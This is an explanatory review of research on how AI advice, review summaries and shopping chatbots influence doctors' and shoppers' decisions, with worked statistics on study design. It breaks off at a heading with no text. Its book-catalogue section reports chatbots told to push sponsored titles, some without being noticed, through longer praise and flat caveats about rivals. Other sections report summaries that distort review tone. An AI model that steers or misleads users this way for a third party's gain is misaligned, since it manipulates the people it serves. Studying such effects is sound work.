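For doctors, the main worry is often that they will follow wrong advice. Models may make too few mistakes in a small study to test this, so researchers add errors deliberately. Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, registered a trial in which every doctor sees ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases. Half of the doctors see deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations, while the rest see none. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* makes the same comparison between flawed and error-free advice.

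Correct advice helps doctors, so a trial that compares it only with wrong advice mixes two effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors score 70 percent on a case alone, 80 percent with correct advice and 62 percent with wrong advice. The trial would find a difference of 18 points. Only 8 of those points are harm compared with having no model, and the other 10 are benefit that the doctors missed. Both numbers are useful, but measuring them separately requires a group without advice.

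The result also depends heavily on which errors the researchers choose. Even a specialist might accept a subtly wrong diagnosis, while nobody would accept an absurd one. Three errors in six cases is also far more than a hospital would tolerate in a tool it had bought, and doctors who spot one error may be more suspicious of all later advice. Comparing the two groups on the three cases with correct advice would show some of that suspicion.

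### Separating good reliance from bad

Instead of using a comparison group that gets no advice, researchers can have everyone answer alone, then see the advice and answer again. Without the first answer, they can't tell a doctor who followed the model from one who would have reached the same diagnosis anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice, and 20 of them used this design at least in part.

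Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures for this design. Both use only the cases where exactly one of the two, the person or the model, was right at the start:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person was wrong, the model was right and the person's final answer was right ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the model right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person was right, the model was wrong and the person's final answer was right ÷ all cases where the person was right and the model wrong

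The ideal for both is 100 percent. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) applies them to dermatologists. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies them to lay people choosing between a cold, influenza and dengue, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) applies them to lay people trying to tell genuine reviews from deceptive ones.

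Take 200 invented decisions by doctors:

| Doctor's first answer | Model's advice | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 26 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 65 percent (26 of 40), and relative self-reliance is 75 percent (15 of 20). Accuracy rises from 70 percent (140 of 200) to 80.5 percent (161 of 200).

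Doctors who copied the model every time would have a relative AI reliance of 100 percent and a relative self-reliance of zero, yet their accuracy would be 80 percent, almost the same as before. Accuracy alone can't distinguish doctors who weigh the advice from doctors who always follow it, and it was the most common measure in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

The two measures leave out the bottom row of the table, where the model's advice matches a mistake the doctor has already made. This seems like a real gap, since false reassurance could stop a doctor from ordering the test that would have revealed the mistake. Raees and Papangelis describe an older method that counts these cases as over-reliance, but it can't show whether the advice affected the decision.

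Grouping decisions by whether the physician and the model were right also leaves small denominators. Chanda and colleagues collected 736 decisions, but the physician was initially right and the model wrong in only 48. Committing to an answer first probably makes people more independent than they would be at work, where the suggestion may be on the screen before they have formed an opinion.

### Offering a tool at random

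All of these designs control what people read. In real life, people choose whether to use a chatbot, and those who do differ from those who don't. In Chen and colleagues' hospital study, patients who used the chatbot were more often young, male and employed than those who ignored it. Comparing users with non-users would therefore mix the chatbot's effect with the effects of age, sex and employment.

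The solution is to randomise the offer and compare everyone who received it with everyone who did not:

intention-to-treat effect = average outcome among people offered the tool − average outcome among people not offered it

This is the right number for a hospital that is deciding whether to offer a chatbot, because some of its patients will always ignore it. The effect on those who do use it requires one more step:

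treatment-on-the-treated effect = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (share of users among those offered − share of users among those not offered)

For example, suppose a clinic offers a chatbot to 1,000 patients and not to another 1,000. Of the patients offered the chatbot, 250 use it, and nobody else can. Doctors write prescriptions for 680 patients in the group with the offer and 700 in the other. The intention-to-treat effect is 68 − 70 = −2 percentage points. Dividing by 0.25, the share of the first group who used the chatbot, gives a treatment-on-the-treated effect of −8 points. This works because 20 fewer patients in that group got prescriptions, and if the whole difference comes from the 250 users, the effect on them is 20 out of 250.

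The division assumes that the offer affects patients only through their use of the chatbot. Chen and colleagues' patients received a personal link to the chatbot, and the hospital also sent a separate message encouraging them to use it before their visit. A patient might read the message and write down some questions for the doctor without ever opening the chatbot. If 5 of the 20 missing prescriptions in the invented clinic arose this way, the true effect on users would be 15 out of 250, or 6 points instead of 8. The intention-to-treat effect would still be correct.

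The result also applies only to people who would accept such an offer. It doesn't show what would happen if a hospital required every patient to talk to a chatbot, including those who would rather not.

Another problem is that patients share doctors. A doctor who has heard ten patients question their antibiotics may start prescribing fewer to everyone, including patients without the chatbot. This spillover, as economists call it, makes the chatbot's effect look smaller than it is, because the comparison group changes too. Chen and colleagues therefore randomised twice. They first assigned two-thirds of the doctors to a group whose patients might be offered the chatbot, then offered it to half of those doctors' patients. None of the remaining doctors' patients received the offer.

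Here is how that would reveal a spillover, again with invented numbers:

| Patients | Share with a prescription |
|---|---|
| Offered the chatbot | 62% |
| Not offered it, but seeing the same doctors | 64% |
| Not offered it, and seeing doctors none of whose patients were | 70% |

Among patients of the same doctor, the offer seems to lower prescribing by only 2 points. But doctors who had been seeing patients with the offer also prescribed 6 points less to patients without it, so the full effect is 8 points.

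Chen and colleagues had data on many thousands of visits, but their test for spillovers compares randomised groups of doctors, and there were only 179 doctors. The test is therefore weaker than the number of visits suggests. A few unusually heavy prescribers in one group could hide a modest spillover or make it look as if there was one.

### How many people it takes

By convention, researchers plan for 80 percent power at 5 percent significance. If the true difference is as large as they assume, they have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If there is no difference, they have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. For two groups in which shares p₁ and p₂ of the people buy, the number needed is roughly:

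people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.842, the values that correspond to the two conventions. Detecting a difference between 52 and 84 percent requires 7.85 × (0.2496 + 0.1344) ÷ 0.1024, or about 30 people per group. Detecting a difference between 50 and 55 percent requires about 1,560 per group.

Because the difference is squared in the denominator, halving it roughly quadruples the required sample. In the headset example, detecting the difference between the skewed summary and the faithful one (75 against 58 percent) would take about 120 people per group, while detecting the difference between the faithful summary and the original (58 against 50 percent) would take about 600. A study with 30 people per group that finds no effect therefore rules out very little.

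For the same reason, a study needs many more patients when few of them use the tool. Detecting an 8-point drop in prescriptions, from 70 to 62 percent, takes about 550 patients per group if everyone uses the chatbot. If only a quarter do, the difference between the groups falls to 2 points and the study needs about 8,400 per group. The hypothetical clinic, with 1,000 patients per group, would most likely have missed the effect. Chen and colleagues randomised the offer of a tool across 12,498 appointments.

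Studies of doctors are usually much smaller, presumably because doctors' time is expensive. Chanda and colleagues recruited 46, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72. Akhtar and colleagues planned for 25 per group, which they expected would let them detect a difference of 8 percentage points in diagnostic scores. If they average scores over all six cases and the errors affect only the three cases that contain them, the errors would have to lower scores on those three by an average of 16 points to produce that difference.

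Researchers often try to save money by asking each person for many decisions, but ten decisions from one person are worth less than one decision from each of ten people. Somebody who likes gadgets will say yes to most of them whatever the summary says. The usual correction is:

equivalent number of independent decisions = total decisions ÷ [1 + (decisions per person − 1) × correlation]

The correlation measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's decisions) to 1 (always the same). If 70 people make 10 choices each and the correlation is 0.2, the 700 choices carry as much information as 700 ÷ 2.8 = 250 independent ones. With half of the people in each group, the smallest difference the study can reliably detect between rates near 50 percent is about 18 points. Treating all 700 choices as independent would give about 11 points.

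Adding choices per person soon adds little information. If the same 70 people made 100 choices each, the equivalent number of independent choices would rise only from 250 to about 337, whereas 140 people making 10 choices each would give 500. The penalty is smaller when every person sees both kinds of text, for different products, because a general fondness for gadgets then affects choices under both equally. Statistical methods can account for the rest. Wang and colleagues' model gives every participant and every product its own baseline, and Chanda and colleagues calculate their margins of error by resampling whole physicians instead of single decisions.

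The products or medical cases in an experiment are a sample, just as the participants are. Wang and colleagues used a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags, so adding more participants would not show whether the results hold for hotels.

### What counts as a decision

Stated intention is the easiest outcome to measure, but it is the weakest evidence of how people decide. A participant who ticks "very likely to purchase" spends nothing, and is probably easier to sway than someone making a real purchase. Wang and colleagues asked people to imagine buying for a friend, so that their own budgets and needs would interfere less. This makes the effect of the texts easier to see, but it makes the task even less like real shopping.

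Diagnoses of written cases belong at about the same level, since no patient gets hurt if a doctor is careless. But they can be more informative than a yes-or-no answer. Akhtar and colleagues' scoring gives points for findings that support or oppose each diagnosis and for sensible next steps, so it can detect an error that damages the reasoning without changing the final answer.

Willingness to pay is a more informative measure because it shows how strong the preference is. Alessa and colleagues asked for it alongside the purchase choice. The answer is still hypothetical unless it has consequences. Economists often add consequences by asking participants to name the most they would pay and then drawing a price at random. If the random price is lower than the participant's maximum, the participant has to buy at that price, so they have no reason to exaggerate.

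Real purchases are better evidence than ratings, especially if researchers can also see who returns the product. The medical equivalents are prescriptions and test orders in hospital records, which Chen and colleagues used. These outcomes matter in themselves, and nobody can produce them just to please a researcher. They are also noisier, because a purchase depends on delivery times and a prescription depends on the doctor as well as the patient. An effect that is large on a rating scale may therefore be hard to detect in sales data even if it is real.

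Even an actual order leaves open whether the patient needed it.

### How much skew it takes

A dose-response curve shows how the effect on decisions grows with the amount of skew. A peer reviewer pointed out that Alessa and colleagues' paper lacked one.

To draw the curve, researchers would make several versions of one summary and randomly assign one to each participant. Suppose a fair digest of a vacuum cleaner's reviews mentions four complaints, and other versions leave out one, two, three or all of them. As more complaints are left out, the share of participants who buy might climb evenly, from 50 percent to 55, 60, 65 and 70. Or it might go from 50 percent to 51, 52, 68 and 70, because most people only want to know whether there are any serious complaints, and two are enough to warn them off. A study that compared only the fair version with the one that omits all four complaints would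 find a 20-point difference in both cases. But if a shop's digests typically drop one complaint, the share who buy would rise by 5 points in the first case and only 1 point in the second.

Researchers can then combine the curve with the rates at which models alter texts. If 80 percent of a shop's digests are fair, 15 percent are mildly skewed and raise purchases by 2 points, and 5 percent reverse the verdict and raise them by 20, the average effect is 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.3 points. The rare reversals account for 1 of the 1.3 points, so the shop should fix them first.

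Measuring the effect of the mildest versions directly is very hard, because detecting a difference between 50 and 51 percent would take about 39,000 people per group. Researchers can fit a single curve through all the versions to make better use of the answers, but then they have to assume the shape they set out to learn. A large retailer could run the test directly because it has enough customers.

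## Experiments on shoppers

Alessa and colleagues selected cases where a model had turned a neutral or negative product review into a positive summary. They then had people make purchasing decisions after reading either the summary or the original review. After reading the summary, participants chose the product about 84 percent of the time, compared with about 52 percent after reading the original, and were willing to pay 4.5 percent more for it.

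UC San Diego's press release adds that 70 people took part and the products included headsets, headlamps and radios. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* also mentions kettles, water filters and video doorbells, and reports that the team recruited the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

The two accounts describe the task differently. According to the press release, participants said whether they would buy the product, whereas ScienceBlog reports that they chose between two manufacturers of the same kind of product, one with a summary that made its review sound more positive and one whose text kept its original tone.

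ScienceBlog's version, in which participants had to pick one of two brands, seems more plausible because it explains the 52 percent. That is close to the even split expected if the original reviews gave them no reason to prefer either brand. If participants were instead deciding whether to buy, about half would have bought a product after reading a lukewarm or bad review, which is surprisingly high. On ScienceBlog's reading, the false praise raised a product's chances of being chosen from roughly even to about five in six. That is a large effect on which headlamp people choose, but it doesn't show that anyone would buy a headlamp they would otherwise have done without.

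A choice between two brands would also explain why the effect on price was so much smaller. Suppose a shopper values two similar kettles at 40 dollars each, and a favorable summary raises the value of one by 4.5 percent, to 41.80. The shopper should then pick that kettle every time, although their opinion of it has hardly changed. The price estimate is fairly precise, since the test statistic (t = 4.4) implies a margin of error of about two points. The true increase is probably between 2.5 and 6.5 percent.

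### Percent and percentage points

Alessa and colleagues write in the abstract of the published paper that people are "32% more likely" to purchase a product after reading a model's summary, and the press release opens with the same figure. It should be 32 percentage points, the difference between 84 and 52 percent, as ScienceBlog reported. An increase of 32 percent would have raised the share from 52 to only 69 percent.

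Live Science reports shares of 83.7 and 52.3 percent, a gap of 31.4 percentage points. Participants were therefore 60 percent more likely to choose the product after reading the summary. The headline, read literally, understates that increase by almost half.

### Seventy people, about 700 choices

Alessa and colleagues compared purchases using a chi-squared test, which measures how far the observed counts are from the counts expected if the texts made no difference. They got a value of 78, whereas in a comparison like this one, a value above 3.84 would come up by chance less than 5 percent of the time.

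Seventy people making one choice each could not have produced a value that high with these percentages. It takes nearly 700 choices. These counts fit all the published figures:

| Text | Chose the product | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive summary | 293 | 57 | 350 |
| Original review | 183 | 167 | 350 |

They give 83.7 and 52.3 percent, and a chi-squared of 78.0 with the usual correction for small tables, so each person very likely made ten choices.

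An ordinary chi-squared test treats all 700 choices as independent, which they can't be if each person made ten. For willingness to pay, the team used a mixed-effects model, which can account for repeated answers from one person. For the purchases, they told their reviewers only that they had used a chi-squared test.

The result survives the correction for repeated choices anyway, even in the less favourable case, in which each person read only one kind of text:

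| Correlation between one person's choices | Chi-squared | 95 percent interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all independent) | 78 | 25 to 38 points |
| 0.2 | 28 | 21 to 42 points |
| 1 (all ten identical) | 7.8 | 11 to 52 points |

Chance is an unlikely explanation even in the last row, which is unrealistically pessimistic. The correction instead changes how precisely we can estimate the size of the effect.

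The choice of products is a bigger concern than the choice of participants. Ten choices per person suggests only about ten kinds of product, and the team selected the texts for extreme changes of tone. ScienceBlog reports that the effect held for nearly every product category, so a single unusual product probably doesn't explain all of it. But nobody can calculate from these results how large the effect would be for a typical summary of a typical review.

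### What the originals can't rule out

The experiment compared AI summaries with the original reviews. Live Science reported that people were more likely to buy after reading an AI summary "than one written by a human", but no one in the experiment read a human-written summary. There was also no group that read a faithful summary of similar length.

Some of the 31 points may therefore come from brevity or polish rather than the change of tone. If the originals were as long as the reviews in the team's main sample, some participants read about 1,600 words of mixed opinion while others read a short paragraph.

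Even so, the tone probably accounts for most of the gap, since it is hard to see how brevity alone could lead shoppers to buy a product after reading a bad review.

Labelling a summary as AI-written could also affect shoppers, and Amazon and other sites usually label theirs. In a discussion on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, Holtz describes a paper by Choi and colleagues that compares identical, balanced summaries with and without such a label. The labelled summaries drew more interest from consumers early on but led to fewer purchases later. If that holds generally, a laboratory experiment that leaves out the label could overstate how much a shop's summaries increase sales.

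Distrust may also limit the effect. In an experiment with 291 people, adding an AI-written review summary made no significant difference to how much they trusted the information or how helpful they found it. They trusted positive summaries less than negative or two-sided ones. The experiment measured attitudes, not purchases, so it doesn't contradict Alessa and colleagues, but it suggests that some shoppers are skeptical of positive summaries.

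### The effect of an average summary

The average effect has to be far smaller than 32 points, and a rough estimate multiplies the effect of a bad summary by how often one occurs. In the preprint by Alessa and colleagues, between 3.7 and 4.0 percent of the Amazon summaries went from neutral or negative to positive, depending on the model. That gives:

0.04 × 32 points ≈ 1.3 points

If 1,000 shoppers each read one randomly chosen summary instead of the review behind it, about 13 more of them would choose the product.

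This calculation depends on several assumptions, some of them doubtful. It treats every change to positive as being as influential as the extreme cases in the experiment, which makes 1.3 points too high. It also attributes the whole gap to tone and treats the classifier's labels as correct. However, it leaves out any effect of a summary that doesn't change the label, which pushes the estimate down. For example, a summary could turn a mildly positive review into a rave, and both would be labeled "positive".

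It also applies rates from old models and very long reviews to whatever a shop uses today. It assumes that shoppers read only the summary, but on a product page they can read the reviews as well. Wang and colleagues studied that situation with 278 people.

The most serious omission is that models also make reviews sound worse. Nobody has measured what those changes do to purchases, but one can guess. Suppose that moving a review one step up, from negative to neutral or from neutral to positive, adds 20 points to the share who choose the product, and that moving it one step down subtracts 20. A complete reversal counts as two steps. The 20 is invented, but it is in a sensible range, because the 32 points came from a mixture of one-step and two-step changes. The average effects are then, in percentage points:

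| Model | Counting only changes to positive | Counting all changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | +1.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.2 | −2.5 |

So even the direction of the average effect is uncertain. For three of the models, the gains and losses nearly cancel out. Phi-3-mini's summaries would reduce purchases because the model so often turned positive reviews into neutral ones. If bad news affected shoppers 30 percent more strongly than good news, the average would be negative for all four models.

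The summaries could harm shoppers even if their average effect were zero, because the gains go to products whose reviewers were unhappy and the losses go mostly to products whose reviewers liked them. A shop might sell the same number of headsets as before while more of its customers end up with the worse one.

These figures also concern summaries of single reviews. In a summary of several hundred reviews, random changes could average out, or the model could make the same kind of change at every step and the changes could add up. We can't tell from the calculation above which would happen.

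### One wrong number in a search tool

In the purchase experiment, the tone changed while the facts about the product stayed roughly the same. But when a shopper asks a model a question, the model determines which facts the shopper sees and may get one wrong.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery service in a city and choosing between two SUVs. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space, with the back seats folded down, relative to its length, so the question had a correct answer, unlike most shopping questions. Each person compared five pairs of vehicles, using either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences.

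For the first four pairs, accuracy was 95 percent with the model and 92 percent with ordinary search, a difference well within chance. People using the model took an average of 1.6 minutes per pair, and those using ordinary search took 3.4.

The fifth pair included a 2020 Toyota 4Runner, which the researchers chose because the language model tended to give its cargo space with the back seats up. In an invented example, a vehicle 16 feet long holds 90 cubic feet with the seats down and 47 with them up, while a rival 15 feet long holds 63 with the seats down. The first vehicle should win on cargo space per foot of length, with 5.6 cubic feet against 4.2, but it loses if the seats-up figure is used, because its result drops to 2.9.

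On this pair, 93 percent of the people with ordinary search chose correctly, compared with 47 percent of those with the model. The sample was small, and the interval for the second figure runs from 34 to 61 percent, but chance is not a reasonable explanation for a gap this large.

In the search logs, 30 of the 51 people who used the language model asked only one question. The tool gave 23 of them a wrong answer and 7 a right one, and all 30 chose accordingly. Most of the 23 had pasted the instructions into the search box, while the 7 had asked in their own words. The 11 people who asked at least four questions all got correct answers and chose the right vehicle. Nobody who saw the wrong figure for cargo space asked for it again, although it was strangely small for a large SUV.

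The two groups also rated their results as equally reliable, and the people with the model enjoyed the search more (4.4 against 3.1 out of 5). Their ratings covered all five pairs, and the tool had mostly been right, so a good score was understandable. But this means a company couldn't detect this kind of error by asking customers whether they were satisfied.

Participants received four dollars regardless of how well they chose. Someone spending 40,000 dollars on a real car would presumably check more, and might also visit a dealer to inspect the car.

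### Highlighting the doubtful numbers

In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a warning would help. They used GPT-3, an older model, because it gave the probability of each piece of text it produced. One group saw measurements in red if the probability was 50 percent or less and in green otherwise. A second group saw only the red coloring, and a third saw plain text. Participants compared three pairs of vehicles, and the tool was likely to make a mistake on the last pair.

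| What people saw | Correct on the last pair |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 26% |
| Red for doubtful numbers | 53% |
| Red and green | 58% |

The highlighting worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people whose first question covered the whole comparison, 2 of 19 with plain text asked a useful follow-up question on the last pair, compared with 15 of 31 with either kind of highlighting. On the pair before, where the tool was right, 5 of 24 did, which suggests that people checked when they had a reason to, rather than simply because the text was highlighted.

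The set-up favoured the highlighting, though. The researchers had given the model the true measurements for everything except the first question about the last pair, so the mistakes were mostly highlighted in red, and anyone who asked again could get the right number. A real tool can be wrong with high confidence and may repeat its mistake when asked again. Green highlighting on a wrong number might then do harm by discouraging the shopper from checking. Even under these favourable conditions, more than four in ten people with highlighting chose the wrong vehicle.

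### Chatbots that promote a product

Both experiments involved unintended errors. A shop could also instruct its assistant to favour certain products, and newer models are very good at following that instruction.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who read eBooks to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The researchers secretly designated one in five books as sponsored, at random, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse. Participants unaffected by any promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

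Five groups of about 400 people took part. One used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and showed books in a row that people could swipe through.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
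| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

The second and third rows have the same chatbot, books and layout, and differ only in whether the model had instructions to persuade. This makes the experiment much cleaner than the one with the review summaries. About 34 of every 100 people chose a sponsored book because of how the chatbot presented it. The models didn't differ significantly from one another.

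The chat format itself had little effect. Moving from the search page to the neutral chatbot added 4.4 points, which could be due to chance. A shop that puts sponsored books first but describes all books evenly gives its sponsors a small advantage at most.

Salvi and colleagues also found that the persuasive chatbots' descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than those of other books. These descriptions almost always contained superlatives or emotional language, and they more often appealed to what the person had said about themselves. The chatbots gave the other books short, flat descriptions or a caveat. They rarely made things up, and did so only about 3 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others.

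The chatbots' caveats about the alternatives and flat descriptions of them seem to have influenced shoppers more than praise for the sponsored books. Conversations in which the chatbot talked down the alternatives were the most likely to end with the shopper choosing a sponsored book. This is only a correlation, because the chatbots adapted to each person, and a hesitant shopper might both prompt more caveats and be easier to persuade. But the effect is plausible, because if the chatbots praised every sponsored book highly, the praise can't explain why some shoppers resisted and others didn't.

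It also makes the practice hard to regulate. An article in ProMarket notes that consumer protection law has traditionally dealt with false claims, omissions and recognisable advertising, while a conversational assistant can steer people through which products it shows and how it describes them. For example, "the pacing may not suit everyone" is true of nearly every novel, but it misleads readers when the chatbot says it only about books that nobody has paid to promote.

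### How many people noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotion. Only 22.3 percent of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot said yes, although 61.2 percent had picked a sponsored book. Among those who used the chatbot instructed to hide its intent, 14.6 percent said yes.

People who did notice were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured. With the persuasive chatbot, about 80 percent of the books they named were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues combine the two questions into a single score, which counts everyone who reported no bias as zero:

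detection accuracy = share who reported bias × share of the books they named that were sponsored

This score is about 17.9 percent (0.223 × 0.801) for the persuasive chatbot, 9.5 percent for the chatbot that hid its intent, and around 3 percent in the two groups without persuasion.

The 22.3 percent figure may overstate people's ability to notice bias. Judging by their scores, roughly one in ten participants in the two groups without persuasion also reported bias, and they were mostly wrong about which books it favoured. Some people will say yes because the question itself makes them suspicious. If one in ten of the participants who faced persuasion would have said yes anyway, only about one in eight reported bias because of the persuasion.

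The warning and labels raised the detection score to 35.1 percent, which is surprisingly low given that the researchers had told these participants about the promotion in advance. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants saw the labels but didn't connect them with the way the chatbot was talking. Some participants may also have known about the sponsorship but not thought of it as "bias", since the shop had been open about it. The score would then underestimate what they knew.

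The labels also didn't significantly reduce the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The share fell by 5.7 points, with a margin of error of about 7, so the labels could have reduced it by as much as 12 points or not at all. The two groups took part in separate studies about three weeks apart. These results don't rule out that labels help, but a label that removes a fifth of the effect would still leave most of it.

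### Did the steering make people worse off?

Salvi and colleagues offered each participant a dollar instead of the book. If the chatbots had talked people into books they didn't want, people in the chatbot groups should have taken the money more often. In each group, between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, and the differences were not significant. The researchers had predicted that the chatbot groups would keep their books more often, but they still take the result as a sign that the persuasion produced genuine conviction.

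That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. With about 400 people per group, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more, so it could have missed a smaller loss of interest. Most participants also preferred $1 to a book that cost $7.40 on average. People who care that little about their choice are probably easy to steer and have little to regret.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone reconsider. In the three groups with persuasive chatbots, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points. The researchers call this drop modest, and it is small as a share of all participants, but only about a third had kept their book before the reveal, so roughly one in seven of those people changed their minds. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels from the beginning, so the labels had evidently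 not given them all the information they wanted. In the search group the share fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance.

People are easier to persuade when a book costs less than ten dollars, because few mind ending up with the wrong one. Choosing the sponsored books at random made persuasion harder. A real advertiser would pay to promote a thriller to people who like thrillers, and might need far less persuasion to sell it.

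## Review digests on live platforms

In Alessa and colleagues' purchase experiment, each summary condensed a single review. A shop's digest condenses hundreds or thousands, so its designers have to decide which opinions to count before a model writes anything. Amazon's method has roughly four steps, according to research on its digests and to HKU SPACE's *Going beyond AI assistants*, a copy of a post by the company's cloud division:

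1. Amazon filters out reviews that it has identified as fake or useless.
2. Conventional machine-learning software looks for keywords that many reviews mention, such as "noise level".
3. The software rates each mention of a keyword as positive or negative and combines the ratings into one sentiment. Shoppers see a green check mark for positive, an orange minus sign for negative and grey for neutral.
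4. A small language model turns the keywords and their sentiments into a paragraph.

Most of the skew in such a digest probably arises before the language model starts, because the model works from the keywords and sentiments.

Suppose a travel mug has 1,000 reviews. Of the 300 that mention the lid, 240 praise it and 60 report leaks, so the theme "lid" is positive and the digest may leave out the leaks. Another 10 reviewers complain about a smell. If "smell" becomes a theme, it will be negative, because customers whose mugs don't smell have no reason to mention it. The digest could then warn shoppers about the smell but omit the leaks, which six times as many reviewers reported.

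*Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* (The Star, 2023), a Bloomberg report, describes Amazon review digests that mentioned rare complaints and left out a more common one. The digest for a pack of mason jars mentioned rusting lids, although only 16 of more than 3,000 customers had complained of rust. A digest for tennis balls mentioned a smell that seven reviewers had noticed, out of more than 4,300 ratings. But the digest for a backpack with 21,315 ratings left out its poor-quality straps, which had annoyed more than 900 customers. That is about 4 percent of the ratings, compared with half a percent for the rust.

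Very rare complaints may now be less likely to appear in review digests. In data from September 2025, Amazon showed at most eight themes per product, and the least common theme appeared in 2 to 3 percent of the product's reviews on average.

Apple uses language models at every stage of producing its App Store review digests. One model splits each review into statements with a single topic and sentiment, and another names the topics so that the system can group them. The system then picks popular topics, checks that the chosen statements fit the app's overall rating, and writes a digest of 100 to 300 characters. The check should prevent a few complaints from dominating the digest of a well-liked app, but it could also keep out a serious fault that affects only one type of phone. Apple gives low priority to experiences outside the app, such as bad food from a delivery service, which makes sense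 for judging software but is less helpful to someone deciding where to order food.

### Why fake reviews may count for more

In *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that summarising reviews by their common themes favours reviews that sellers have paid for. Sellers recruit reviewers in private social media groups and refund the price of the product in return for a five-star review. Paid reviewers with little real experience to describe tend to praise the same general merits, like quality and value. Genuine customers describe how the product worked in their own kitchen or on their own commute, so their reviews have less in common.

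In a hypothetical case, 30 of a lamp's 100 reviews are fake, and all 30 praise its quality. Of the 70 genuine reviewers, 20 mention quality, and half of those are unhappy with it. The theme "quality" then has 50 mentions, 40 of them positive. Fake reviews make up 30 percent of all reviews but 60 percent of the mentions of quality, and they turn an even split among genuine reviewers into a clear recommendation. An average star rating would at least give each review the same weight.

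To test the first part of the argument, Zhai and Ching took reviews that earlier studies had linked to both a review-buying seller and a suspected fake reviewer. These averaged 61 words, compared with 45 for other reviews of the same products, and were more similar to one another. A common theme-finding method placed 50 percent of the fake reviews in a shared theme, compared with 42 percent of the rest. If a third of a product's reviews were fake, these rates would raise their share of the reviews used for the digest modestly, to about 38 percent. With another embedding model, the difference between fake reviews and genuine five-star reviews was small enough to be due to chance.

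Amazon's own software may behave differently, so Zhai and Ching also collected data on 16,921 products from Amazon's search results. Nobody knows for certain which reviews are fake, and they relied on three proxies:

- Products that Amazon itself sells should have few fakes, because earlier research found that the company almost never buys reviews.
- RateBud, a website that grades the credibility of a product's reviews, gives some products an A or a B. The researchers treated those with a C or lower as suspicious.
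- Earlier studies had identified particular products whose sellers bought reviews. Amazon has since removed many of those reviews, so this proxy suits old data better than new.

They then divided the total mentions of a product's themes by its number of reviews. A review that mentions two themes counts twice, so eight themes that each appear in 5 percent of reviews would give 40 percent. The figure was 33 percent for products sold by Amazon and 45 percent for other sellers' products. It was 40 percent for products with good RateBud grades and 74 percent for suspicious ones.

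The RateBud comparison may be partly circular. The website grades products partly on the quality and authenticity of their review text. If repetitive reviews lower the grade, products with low grades will have more shared themes whether or not anyone paid for the reviews. The comparison with Amazon's own products avoids this problem, but Amazon chooses what to sell, and its products may attract different customers.

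The digests of suspicious products were also more positive than expected from their ratings. GPT-4.1 converted each digest into a star rating, and the researchers compared products with similar ratings in the same category and on the same page of search results. Digests for Amazon's own products scored 0.07 stars lower than those for other sellers' products. Among other sellers' products, digests for suspicious products scored about 0.10 stars higher than the rest. With a second model, the differences were 0.08 and 0.15. The effects are small, about the size of the smallest step in the average rating that Amazon shows.

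The best evidence that fake reviews are responsible comes from prices. A seller who buys fake reviews by refunding the purchase price pays far more for a review of a $300 vacuum cleaner than of a $20 one, so expensive products should have fewer fakes. The differences between Amazon's products and other sellers' disappeared above about $100. More than a quarter of the products cost over $100, so a shortage of data probably isn't the reason. But genuine customers may also write more formulaic reviews of cheap products because they have less to say about them.

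Zhai and Ching also examined sales ranks, where a lower number means higher sales. After Amazon introduced digests in August 2023, the rank numbers of its own products rose by about 10 percent relative to other sellers' products. The rank numbers of suspicious products fell by about 20 percent relative to the rest. The groups' ranks had followed similar trends in the preceding months.

This part of the argument is weaker because it compares kinds of seller, not products with and without digests. Any other change that favoured outside sellers after August 2023 would produce the same pattern. Amazon also launched the feature for only "a subset of mobile shoppers in the U.S.", which makes a large immediate effect less likely. Finally, the researchers chose their products from search results in September 2025. A little-known seller's product had to do well after 2023 to appear there, whether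 or not its digest helped.

### Do digests raise sales?

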